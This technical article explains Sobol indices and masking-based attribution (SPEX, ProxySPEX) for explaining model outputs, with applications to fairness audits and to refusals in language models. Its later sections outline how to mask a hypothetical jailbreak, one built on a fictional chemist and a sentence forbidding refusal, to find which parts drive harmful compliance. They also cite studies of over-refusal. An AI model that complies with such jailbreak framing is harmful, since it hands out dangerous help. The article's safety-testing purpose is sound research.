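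Correlation can also distort the output of tools that show what an interaction looks like. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) divides a feature's range into intervals and fits a simple additive model to the feature's effect within each. If the features are correlated, the fitted curves can shift up or down from one interval to the next, so a simple interaction may look complicated.

### Formulas for categories and continuous inputs

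Hooker's optimisation problem defines the components but doesn't give a formula for them. Ferrere and colleagues provided explicit constructions in two 2026 papers. For categorical inputs, they extended the signs-over-frequencies recipe to any number of features and categories, and found the size of each piece by solving a system of linear equations.

The decomposition may not be unique when some combinations of feature values never occur. In the simplest example, two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, always agree. The whole signal can then be written as an effect of either feature, and data can't be used to choose between them. If two features are instead never both present, only three combinations remain. A constant and two main effects can match any three values, so describing the model's outputs on those combinations never requires an interaction.

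When some combinations of input values are missing, Ferrere and colleagues add terms one at a time, simplest first, and skip any term that the earlier ones already determine. They tested this on the function sign(X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃), where X₃ was an exact copy of X₂. The method attributed about 78% of the variance to X₁, 11% to X₂ and 11% to their interaction. It dropped X₃ only because X₃ came after X₂ in the list. If X₂ were an applicant's ethnicity and X₃ a perfect proxy for it, whether the audit mentioned ethnicity would depend on the order of the columns.

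On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly. But the features allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, so the classifier could contain interactions that only appear in combinations missing from the dataset. On poker hands, by contrast, main effects explained 0.3% of the variance in a model's output, as expected in a game where a card's value depends on the other cards. With 5,000 terms, the method correctly gave the cards' ranks about ten times as much importance as their suits.

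For continuous inputs, the recipe divides polynomials by the density of the data instead of dividing signs by frequencies. The proof requires each input to have a bounded range and the density to stay above some positive constant throughout the resulting box. Normal distributions meet this condition only if the analyst cuts off their tails. A dataset with both age and years of work experience violates it because no 20-year-old has had a long career.

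The estimator needs only a sample of inputs and the model's outputs for them. Ferrere and colleagues applied it to neural networks, tree models and additive models trained on six datasets. Using at most main effects and pairwise interactions, it reproduced between 85% and 100% of the variance in the models' outputs. For models predicting income from census data, main effects alone reproduced 91% of the variance for a tree model and 94% for a neural network.

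Ferrere and colleagues also tested a function of two features with a third, unused feature correlated with both. Their method gave the unused feature an effect close to zero, whereas conditional averaging would not have. This was an easy test, because the distribution they chose allows no correlation above one third. They present the estimator as a proof of concept and have not worked out how its errors depend on the amount of data or on how well it estimates the density.

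### Protected attributes and their proxies

Correlated features are central to questions of fairness. A lender can delete ethnicity from its data and still treat ethnic groups differently, because the model can infer ethnicity from an applicant's address. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* matches common definitions of fairness to indices of the protected attribute:

| Definition of fairness | What must be equal | What must be zero |
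|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The groups' approval rates | First-order index for the decision |
| No disparate treatment | Decisions on people who differ only in the attribute | Total index for the decision |
| No disparate mistreatment | The groups' error rates | First-order index for the event of an error |
| Equality of odds | The groups' approval rates among people with the same true outcome | Variance between groups within each true outcome, averaged over outcomes |

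Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two ethnic groups, and half of all applicants live in a richer neighbourhood. Let G be 1 for members of one group and N be 1 for the richer neighbourhood. G and N agree for 90% of applicants, which makes their correlation 0.8. Four possible models would have the following indices for G:

| Probability of approval | Gap between the groups | First-order index | Total index |
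|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.4N | 32 points | 64% | 0% |
| 0.4 + 0.2N + 0.2G | 36 points | 90% | 10% |
| 0.4 + 0.4G | 40 points | 100% | 36% |
| 0.4 + 0.4N − 0.32G | 0 points | 0% | 64% |

The model in the top row never uses ethnicity, so it avoids disparate treatment. It still approves one ethnic group far more often, entirely because it uses neighbourhood, which is correlated with ethnicity. The paper calls this a "bouncing" effect. Ethnicity then has a high first-order index but a total index of zero.

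The model in the bottom row also favours the richer neighbourhood, but it adjusts for ethnicity by exactly enough to equalise the approval rates. It satisfies statistical parity by treating otherwise identical applicants differently. A lender that keeps using a proxy in this way can't satisfy both definitions, and the indices don't show which one to give up.

A low total index is also weak evidence that a model makes little direct use of an attribute. In the third row, ethnicity alone determines the probability of approval, yet its total index is only 36% because neighbourhood predicts it so well. If G and N agreed for 99% of applicants, the index would fall to 4%. An auditor who can query the model should switch G while holding N fixed, which would show the full 40-point difference however strong the correlation.

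*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* confirms the general pattern in simulations with a protected attribute S and another feature X. For the formula 0.7X + 0.3S, the first-order and total indices of S are both about 0.16 when the features are independent. A correlation of 0.5 between the features raises the first-order index to about 0.53 and lowers the total index to about 0.09.

The paper also uses two indices from work by Mara and Tarantola. One is a first-order index that excludes the effects of correlation, and the other is a total index that includes them. Together with the usual pair, they separate influence through proxies from influence through interactions. Influence through proxies appears as a gap between the versions of an index that include and exclude correlation. Interactions appear as a gap between a first-order index and the corresponding total index. Computing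 all four requires the distribution of each feature given the others.

An effect that passes through a proxy can be fair. In the paper's example of college admissions, women and men apply to different departments, and some departments are harder to get into. Gender then has a first-order index above zero even if every department ignores it. Whether that is acceptable depends on why women and men choose different departments and why some departments have fewer places, and no index measures those reasons.

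A model can satisfy statistical parity for each attribute separately and still discriminate against a combination of attributes. Suppose a lending model approves only the women from one ethnic group and the men from the other. If all four combinations have equal numbers of people, women and men have the same approval rate, and so do the two ethnic groups, but people in two of the combinations never get a loan. Both first-order indices are zero and both total indices are 100%, as in the earlier example of pounds and kilograms.

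For a protected attribute with two values, the first-order index can be written as

first-order index = share of group 1 × share of group 0 × (gap in approval rates)² ÷ variance of the decision

The index depends heavily on group sizes. If 30% of one group's applications succeed and 70% of the other's, and the groups are equal in size, the index for the yes-or-no decisions is 16%. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 2% of applicants, the same gap gives an index of 1.5%. An auditor who ranked attributes by their indices would tend to overlook the smallest minorities, so the report should also give the gap.

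The paper's tests on real data use Cramér–von Mises indices, which compare whole distributions of outputs instead of variances. In a model trained on 48,842 census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, much of the influence of sex came through other features, so deleting the sex column would not make the predictions fair. For COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier, sex and ethnicity had almost no influence on the predicted risk. Ethnicity did influence the errors, measured against who reoffended within two years, so the conclusion about ethnicity depended on whether the score was the decision or the error.

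In the COMPAS result, every feature, including age and the number of earlier crimes, had an index of about zero once the analysis excluded correlation. This doesn't prove that the tool ignores any particular feature, because features that duplicate each other's information can also produce this result. The results for the real datasets also need some caution because the analysis added noise to yes-or-no features and approximated the correlations with a normal distribution.

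An auditor may also want to know which features produce a known disparity. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2023) uses global sensitivity analysis to divide a classifier's bias among its input features. In the top row of the loan table, such an analysis should attribute the disparity to the neighbourhood.

### Designed prompts and logged prompts

Testers of language models can often avoid these difficulties by crossing the factors of their prompts, or by drawing each factor independently at random, so that the ordinary variance split holds. This removes correlation only among the factors in the design. If the prompts in a rare language are also longer, the language index will include any effect of length.

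Logs of real conversations lack this protection, because people who ask a chatbot for fiction ask about different subjects from people who want help with a spreadsheet. Suppose a chatbot refuses according to topic alone, and fictional framing and sensitive topics are as strongly correlated in the logs as G and N are in the loan example. The framing would then have a first-order index of 64% for the chance of refusal. A developer who saw this index might retrain the chatbot to put less weight on fictional framing, which would not change its refusals because they depend only on topic.

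One remedy is to group the correlated features. If topic and framing are correlated with each other but not with language, the analyst can treat them as one feature, and the indices for that group and for language will add up properly. Iooss and Prieur find this unsatisfactory when the analyst needs an index for each input, as the developer in this example would.

When there are only a few factors, it is better to combine a designed experiment with usage logs. The experiment gives the refusal rate for every combination of topic and framing, including those that users seldom send, and the logs show how often each combination occurs. The refusal rates show that framing makes no difference within any topic. Weighting them by the logged frequencies then shows how refusals are distributed in actual use, and why users who ask for fiction are refused so often.

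## Can masking show which parts of one input drove one output?

Masking avoids the problem of correlated features because the analyst randomly decides whether to keep or remove each part of the prompt, independently of the other parts. The choices are independent even for words that often occur together in English, so the components of functional ANOVA are orthogonal.

However, the indices then measure how the score varies among masked copies of one prompt, which doesn't quite tell a user which words caused a refusal.

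### Even and odd masks

If the coins are fair, every component has a simple formula. Let S be the set of parts that a mask keeps and f(S) the resulting score. For any set T of parts, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, define the Fourier coefficient

F(T) = average of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S) over all possible masks S

where |S ∩ T| is the number of parts in T that the mask keeps. The sign is plus when that number is even and minus when it is odd. For a non-empty T, the coefficient is therefore half the gap between the average score of the "even" masks and that of the "odd" ones. Adding up the coefficients with the same signs recovers every score:

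f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T), summed over all sets T

Each term of this sum is a functional ANOVA component. It depends only on the parts in T, and switching any one of those parts reverses its sign, so it averages to zero over that part's coin. The earlier proof of orthogonality needs nothing more. Since the sign squared is always 1, the variance of the component is F(T)², and

Sobol index of T = F(T)² ÷ Σ F(U)², summed over all non-empty sets U

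For the total index of one part, the numerator is the sum of F(T)² over every set T that contains the part.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why interactions matter. Suppose a classifier scores how favourable a review is, and gives the middle of the sentence invented scores of 0 without "never" or "fails", −1 with either word alone and +1 with both. The four scores average −1/4. Each coefficient below is half of the even masks' average minus the odd masks' average. For "never", the even masks are those that remove it and average −1/2, while the odd masks average 0, so the coefficient is −1/4. For the pair, the even masks keep both words or neither and average 1/2, while the odd masks average −1, so the coefficient is 3/4.

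| Component | F(T) | F(T)² | Share of variance | Contribution to the full phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | −1/4 | 1/16 | 9% | +1/4 |
| "fails" | −1/4 | 1/16 | 9% | +1/4 |
| Both together | +3/4 | 9/16 | 82% | +3/4 |

The last column lists the contributions to the one output the analyst started with. These contributions and the average of −1/4 add up to +1, the full phrase's score.

Each word on its own lowers the score, yet both main effects are positive. Adding "never" lowers the score by 1 point without "fails" and raises it by 2 points with it, for an average gain of half a point. This is why methods that rate single words mark both "never" and "fails" as favourable, which Kang and colleagues give as the typical mistake.

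### Fading out parts of an image

In the 2021 study that introduced Sobol indices for masks, Fel and colleagues faded out regions of an image instead of removing them. They divided the image into an 11 by 11 grid and faded each cell towards a plain background by a random amount between 0 and 1. The parity formula does not apply to these continuous masks, but the variance split still holds because the amounts are independent. They used Jansen's estimator to calculate the total indices of all the cells from 3,936 queries.

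The deletion test compares methods by greying out pixels in order of importance and tracking how quickly the score for the correct class falls. A lower result is better. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the total index scored 0.121, slightly better than the 0.123 of the best method that uses the network's gradients. RISE, the best earlier black-box method, scored 0.127 with about twice as many queries, and deleting pixels in random order scored 0.235. With 492 queries, the total index still scored 0.151.

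The gap between total and first-order indices also showed interactions between parts of an image. In a photograph of cats, the ear tufts mattered only when an eye was also visible.

On text, the Sobol method did worse than a much simpler one. Fel and colleagues ranked the words in 1,000 film-review sentences by importance, then deleted up to 20 words from each in that order. For BERT, a language model they had trained to classify reviews, the total Sobol index had a deletion score of 0.662, where lower is better. Removing one word at a time and measuring the change in output scored 0.531. Part of the gap arose because variance has no sign, so a word that counted against the model's classification could rank as high as one that supported it. Adding a sign to each index improved the score to 0.598.

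Fel and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the masks, which removed half the words on average and so often removed the ones the verdict depended on. When they removed only about one word in twenty, the score improved to 0.527, about the same as for single-word removal. The deletion test starts from the complete sentence, which favours methods that remove few words.

### Masking concepts instead of words

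Single words are often too small a unit to explain an output. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) instead mask concepts inside the network. They collect excerpts that a classifier put in one class, such as favourable reviews, and record its last-layer activations. They then use matrix factorisation to describe each excerpt's activations as a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns, which are the concepts. Random masks scale these weights up and down, and the final step of the classifier turns the altered activations into a score. The variation in that score gives a total Sobol index for each concept. To see what a concept is about, they remove words or clauses from an excerpt and check how much the concept's weight drops.

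*TaCo* (2023) ranks concepts in a similar way to find where a model stores information about gender. In a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, a concept containing words such as "he" and "she" had an importance of 32% for predicting gender and 5% for predicting occupation. Another concept, about professors, had 12% for gender and 33% for occupation. A developer could remove the pronoun concept with little effect on the model's occupation predictions. The decision would be harder for a third concept, which reflected professions with an uneven mix of men and women and had 16% for gender and 12% for occupation.

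These methods need the network's activations, so an outside auditor with only query access to a chatbot has to mask the prompt itself.

### Searching a thousand words with coded masks

A prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible masks and as many Fourier coefficients. That is too many to estimate, but Kang and colleagues found that estimating them all is rarely necessary. Nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, a property called sparsity, and the large ones usually involve fewer than five words. For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, the explanations used 82 coefficients on average.

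Finding those 82 is the hard part. The method, also called SPEX, chooses its masks according to a code instead of deciding at random whether each mask keeps each word. It first draws eight random sets of words. Each of the 256 possible combinations of these sets defines a mask, which keeps a word if the word lies in an odd number of the sets in that combination. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 sums, each adding the coefficients of a huge number of word groups. Because so few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.

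Such a sum shows how large the coefficient is but not which words it belongs to. To identify them, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with some words switched, so that every mask that kept those words now removes them, and every mask that removed them now keeps them. Switching a set of words reverses the sign of F(T) if the set shares an odd number of words with T. For example, if the large coefficient belongs to "never" and "fails", switching "never" reverses the sign of the sum, but switching "acting" does not.

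Switching words one at a time would take 1,000 repeats for a text of 1,000 words. SPEX needs only about 50 because it switches groups of words, chosen using a type of error-correcting code called a BCH code. The pattern of plus and minus signs identifies the words in the interaction, and the code can correct a few signs flipped by smaller coefficients.

SPEX does this for three random groupings. After decoding an interaction, it subtracts the interaction's coefficient from the sum that contains it in each grouping. This may leave another large coefficient alone in one of those sums, so SPEX can decode it in the next round.

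A text of 467 to 973 words requires 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 queries, and one of 93 to 215 words requires 31,488. Starting with four random sets instead of eight reduces these totals to 2,448 and 1,968, but loses some accuracy. The number of queries is therefore high even for short prompts, though doubling a prompt's length adds relatively few.

Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's scores on 10,000 new random masks of the same text. The measure, R² (also called faithfulness), is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. The table compares SPEX with an additive formula that gives each part a single weight.

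| Text | Parts | SPEX | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions across several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions across several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

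With fair coins, the last column, the R² of the best additive formula, equals the sum of the first-order Sobol indices. For short sets of articles, single sentences therefore account for only about 38% of the variance, and interactions account for the rest. That makes sense for questions whose answers require facts from several places. For the film reviews, individual words account for much more of the variance.

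On short texts, SPEX had no clear advantage over methods that list every interaction up to a fixed size. On texts of 16 to 31 sentences, one such method, which included interactions of up to three sentences, scored 0.72, while SPEX scored 0.67. Those methods become too slow as texts grow, but SPEX remained usable.

High faithfulness does not prove that an interaction is meaningful to people, but one example suggests that some are. In a set of articles with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

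The other example is a trick question. Kang and colleagues rewrote the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. They asked OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini whether it is true that you should not pull it, and the model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. They used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the score. A method that rates single words attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX instead found a strong four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was recalling the original puzzle.

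In a follow-up article, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on real sentences. They report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to nearly zero. This is much better evidence than a score on masked text, because the new prompts were fluent and the explanation had predicted which rewording would work.

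### Fewer queries with boosted trees

ProxySPEX, by largely the same team, achieves similar faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries. It also relies on what Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, meaning that if three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. They tested this on 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-caption task. For each example, they listed the feature sets with the largest coefficients, then removed one feature at a time from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also on the list.

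Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model on ordinary random masks. It then fits gradient-boosted trees (a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to predict the score from the mask. It computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, keeps the largest, and can refit them to the original scores. About 200 coefficients were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked.

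A tree's coefficients follow exactly from its leaves. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the coefficients without the splitting word, and half their difference gives the coefficients with it. Take a tree for "never fails" that splits on "never" and then on "fails":

| | Coefficient without "fails" | Coefficient with "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Branch without "never" (scores 0 and −1) | −1/2 | +1/2 |
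| Branch with "never" (scores −1 and +1) | 0 | −1 |
| Half the sum of the branches | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Half the difference of the branches | −1/4 | +3/4 |

The last two rows contain the same four numbers as before: the average, the two main effects and the interaction.

For a prompt with n parts, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts. On average over four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the masked scores about 15% to 25% better than an additive formula. The advantage grew with the number of masks, because the additive formula soon stopped improving. With this many masks, SPEX itself was often no better than the additive formula.

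Researchers can also use the short list of coefficients to calculate which parts to remove for the largest change in the output. Removing the parts that ProxySPEX picked changed the output over 20% more than removing the parts with the largest individual weights. A safety team could use the same calculation to find which three sentences to delete from a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) to restore a refusal.

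Trees do badly when hierarchy fails, meaning that a group of features has a joint effect but no smaller group within it has any. In a simulation with ten such groups of five features, boosted trees could not recover the function well. The assistant that confused pounds and kilograms is a two-feature example, since neither unit had a main effect.

A trigger that needs every part to be present has a simple structure, but a list of its Sobol indices would make it look like many weak effects. Suppose a chatbot complies only if five particular sentences are all in the prompt. All 31 non-empty groups of these sentences then have coefficients of the same size, so each group has a Sobol index of 1/31, or about 3%. It is better to convert the result into "AND" terms, which add an amount only when all the parts in a group are present. A single AND term describes this whole function, and the conversion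 needs no further queries.

### Follow-ups in 2026

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its fitted trees, which can differ from the model's own. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which adds a correction for this. It fits trees to the masked scores, extracts their interactions with a faster algorithm, and then estimates the interactions in the part of the scores the trees failed to predict. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it could handle more than 1,000 features.

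The correction does not always help, because the estimate of what the trees missed is noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of parts and k is the size of the largest interaction of interest. For a 100-word prompt, that means well over 100 queries for pairs of words and well over 10,000 for groups of three. When neither condition holds, they advise using the trees alone.

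ProxySHAP reports Shapley and Banzhaf interactions instead of Sobol indices. The Banzhaf interaction of a set T equals (−2)^|T| × F(T), so it is easy to convert to the coefficient F(T). For "never fails", the interaction is 3, and dividing by (−2)² = 4 gives the coefficient, 3/4.

Searching for interactions sometimes isn't worth the extra model evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that a model uses for arithmetic, treating each head as an on-off feature. A method that estimates only main effects did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of evaluations in this comparison, though it also had far fewer heads to search.

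### How many words to remove

A mask that keeps each word with probability one half almost never leaves a prompt close to the original. In a 100-word prompt, it keeps about 50 words, and only one mask in roughly 60,000 keeps more than 70. So an explanation built on these masks mainly describes how the model responds to fragments.

The analyst can keep more of the text by using biased coins, but this changes the indices. For "never fails", the score is −A − B + 3AB, where A is 1 if the mask keeps "never" and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for "fails". If the mask keeps each word with probability q, each main effect has variance (3q − 1)² × q(1 − q), and the interaction has variance 9q²(1 − q)².

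| Chance of keeping each word | "never" | "fails" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 9/10 | 44% | 44% | 12% |

Every row uses the same classifier and phrase. When the masks keep nine words in ten, removing either word nearly always turns praise into criticism, so each word looks important on its own. No mask rate is the correct one, so a report on masked prompts has to state which one it used.

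The components remain orthogonal with biased coins because the coins are still independent, but the standard parity formula would give the wrong coefficients. For each part in T, the factor of plus or minus 1 must be replaced by (m − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q)), where m is 1 if the mask keeps the part and 0 if not.

### What to put in the gap

Removing a word means replacing it with something, even if only a space. Kang and colleagues replace words with a token for unknown text. Fel and colleagues delete words and fade pixels towards a fixed value. Each choice creates a different set of inputs and so a different function to decompose. Deleting "not" from "do not explain how the lock works" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. If an unknown token replaces "not" instead, the model has to infer the missing word and may well infer "not".

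Language models are rarely trained on text with many masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanations by masking are invalid unless the model's training included masked text, because otherwise they compare outputs for inputs unlike those in its training data. BERT was trained to fill in masked words and comes close to meeting this condition, but most chatbots do not. *Noiser* (2025) adds that the problem is worse for text than for images. A picture with a blurred patch still looks like a picture, but even a small substitution can turn a sentence into something no one would write.

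The objection limits what the indices mean but does not make them wrong. They come from an exact decomposition of the model's real outputs on masked prompts. The model may or may not process the complete prompt in the same way, and this cannot be determined mathematically.

Results from multiple-choice questions give reason for doubt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured interactions by masking the words of a question and its options while holding the surrounding template fixed. They then made a trivial change to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and measured the interactions again. They counted an interaction as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions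 were unstable. Across the whole test, when the answer changed, about half reversed sign and at most 7% stayed similar.

In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Interactions among many words were generally the least stable. If a safety team used a four-word interaction to explain a refusal, changing the capitalization elsewhere in the prompt might invalidate the explanation without changing the refusal.

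These percentages may overstate the problem for Sobol indices. Qin and colleagues used AND and OR terms. A basic AND term for four words depends on only 16 scores, from prompts in which every other word is masked, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over masks of the whole text. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form partly because it keeps small errors in the scores small, while AND terms can magnify them. Even so, it would be sensible to repeat any masking analysis under a few harmless changes to the prompt and report only the interactions that persist.

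### Tests that use the same masks

Most evaluations of these methods have the same weakness as the methods, because both rely on masked copies of one text. An R² of 0.87 means that the explanation predicts how the model responds to other randomly masked copies of that text. It doesn't show whether the explanation also predicts responses to rewordings or to complete prompts on similar subjects.

Deletion tests stay closer to the original text, but an incomplete explanation can still score well on them. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the most influential words with spaces in examples from HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. A gradient-based method did well on this test by picking out explicit terms for the targeted group. But its recall was low, which *DMDIntel* attributes to the method missing less explicit words that mattered in context. If one slur is enough to produce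 the label, deleting it changes the output even if the explanation left out other relevant words.

Rewriting the prompt in natural language, as in the trolley example, avoids both problems. It takes more work because a person or another model has to write each version, so it is best used to check the few interactions that an easier search has found.

### Masking with a harm score

No published study appears to have applied SPEX or ProxySPEX to refusals or harmful compliance. The steps can still be described for a hypothetical jailbreak prompt that surrounds a harmful request with 40 sentences of story.

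It is better to mask only the 40 sentences around the request and keep the harmful request itself the same in every query. If the tester masked the request too, half the copies would have no clear request. The chatbot would respond with confusion, a judge would call that harmless, and the indices would mostly show which words make the request intelligible. The coin flips for the surrounding sentences are still independent when the request is fixed. Replacing each removed sentence with a neutral one of similar length, instead of leaving a gap, would make the prompts more natural.

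Choosing a score takes more care here than in a classification task. For long answers, Kang and colleagues score how likely the model is to reproduce its original response. In a safety test, a masked prompt that led to a different but equally dangerous answer would get a low score, so the indices would show which parts of the prompt drove the response's wording rather than its harmfulness.

A score that takes less computation is the log-probability that the response starts with "I can't". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses it for a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. About 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts began with these words. But the log-probability predicted only moderately well whether the model would refuse. When a prompt the model refused was compared with one it answered, the refused prompt had the higher score about 76% of the time.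 A tester would need to check again how well the score predicts refusal on masked prompts, and many commercial interfaces do not return the necessary probabilities.

The remaining option is to have a judge label the full responses. With Butler and colleagues' largest budget, ProxySPEX would need about 1,700 masks for the 40 sentences. At 500 tokens per response, that is about 850,000 tokens for one jailbreak. SPEX at its standard setting would need 27,648 queries.

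One response per mask may be enough. Sampling noise inflates total indices from Jansen's estimator, but it largely cancels in a Fourier coefficient, which is a signed average of all the scores. With 1,700 yes-or-no labels, the coefficient's standard error is at most 0.012 if the tester first subtracts the average score. Squaring the coefficient to get an index adds a small upward bias, which matters mainly when the tester sums hundreds of tiny coefficients.

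Rare combinations are a bigger obstacle than noise. If the jailbreak works only when five particular sentences are present, about 53 of the 1,700 fair-coin masks will contain all five. If it needs ten, only one or two masks will contain them all, and the search will probably find nothing. Keeping each sentence with probability 0.9 would leave all ten in place in about a third of the masks.

Suppose the analysis finds a strong interaction between a sentence that sets up a fictional chemist and another that forbids the character from refusing. The tester should then paraphrase both sentences and, as a separate test, remove each one from the complete prompt, sampling several responses to every version. If compliance depends on the ideas, the paraphrases should produce it as often as the originals. If compliance collapses when the sentences are paraphrased, as the trolley error did, the model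 was reacting to particular words.

Existing work on refusals does not measure such interactions. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses gradients to find the words behind needless refusals, such as "dangerous" and "explode" in a request for a cake recipe. This requires access to the network and rates each word separately. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) appends one word at a time to the intact request, which avoids gaps in the text but cannot show how words already in the request work together. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) applies a global sensitivity measure to false refusals, but it varies personas and prompt wordings rather than parts of a single prompt. In the cake request, the obvious pair to test is "explode" and "with flavor". A large interaction that lowered the chance of refusal would show that the model had taken the harmless meaning into account, even if the effect of "explode" alone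 was still strong enough to cause a refusal.

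## Which prompt features drive refusal and harmful compliance in language models?

In experiments on refusal, the choice of model usually accounts for more of the variation than any feature of the prompt. The system prompt, persona and wording also affect refusal, but the size and sometimes the direction of their effects differ between models. Most of this evidence comes from crossed (or factorial) experiments, which test every combination of a few values for each of several factors.

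If a crossed experiment gives every combination of factors equal weight, the factors are independent, and analysing its variance is functional ANOVA. Each share of variance is then a Sobol index for the combinations tested, apart from the noise in the scores.

### Parts of a harmful request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, ran a small factorial experiment on AI agents that can fetch web pages. They split each of 147 harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a modifier (such as "step by step"). They then made eight versions of each request, one for every combination of keeping or removing the three parts. To remove a topic or operation, they replaced it with neutral wording, and they simply deleted modifiers. They measured the share of requests for which the agent called its tool to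 fetch a given page.

Averaged over seven open-weight models, the harmful operation reduced tool calls by 19 percentage points, the topic by 8 and the modifier by 7. The effects ranked in the same order for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When an on-off factor is present half the time, the variance of its main effect is one quarter of the square of the difference it makes. The operation therefore accounts for 5.6 times as much variance as the topic, although its effect is 2.4 times as large.

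The operation's effect varies so much between models that using the 19-point average to predict one model's behaviour could easily give the wrong answer. The operation reduced tool calls by 40 points in Llama-3.2-3B but increased them by 6 in Mistral-7B. With the seven models weighted equally, the operation's main effect has a variance of 91 squared percentage points, and its interaction with the choice of model has a variance of 66.

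Replacing the operation often makes the request harmless, so some of this effect is desirable. The replacements also changed the request's vocabulary and sometimes its fluency, so Nawal and colleagues do not attribute all 19 points to harmful meaning.

Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of the original harmful requests but gave a harmful response to 67% of them, mostly by answering from memory. Fewer tool calls therefore do not necessarily mean less harm, and a Sobol index for tool calls could be very different from one for harmful responses.

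System prompts also affect tool use. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared system prompts that encouraged tool use with others that reinforced safety. The rate of safe behaviour in tool calls went from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 95% for Claude. These ranges show that the system prompt matters more for GPT-5.2, but calculating its share of the variance would also require measuring the variation due to everything else.

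### Eight types of system prompt

Each of the eight types of system prompt that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested sets a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- obeying higher-ranking instructions
- distrusting instructions in outside text
- giving safe help
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

A vague prompt names only the priority, an explicit one also states when it applies, and the clearest prompts add a default action for uncertain cases.

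To separate discriminability from willingness to refuse, they calculated two rates for each model and type of prompt at each level of clarity. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refused, and FA (for "false alarm") is the share of safe requests that it refused. The two scores are

discriminability = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones has a discriminability of 2.5 and a criterion of 0.4. If it starts refusing 90% and 11%, its discriminability stays at 2.5 but its criterion falls to about zero. It has become readier to refuse without getting any better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

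The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that prioritised answering and 0.30 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. For a model of average discriminability, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a default action. Clarity had no reliable effect on discriminability. The type of prompt had a small effect, with average discriminability ranging from 2.25 to 2.46.

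The labels behind these scores came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that was given the responses but not the requests. A human rater checked 105 responses and agreed with the final labels on 72. The labels matched 18 of the 21 responses that the rater identified as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 identified as safe help. The results for refusal are therefore more trustworthy than those for the finer categories.

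### How 0.286 becomes 2%

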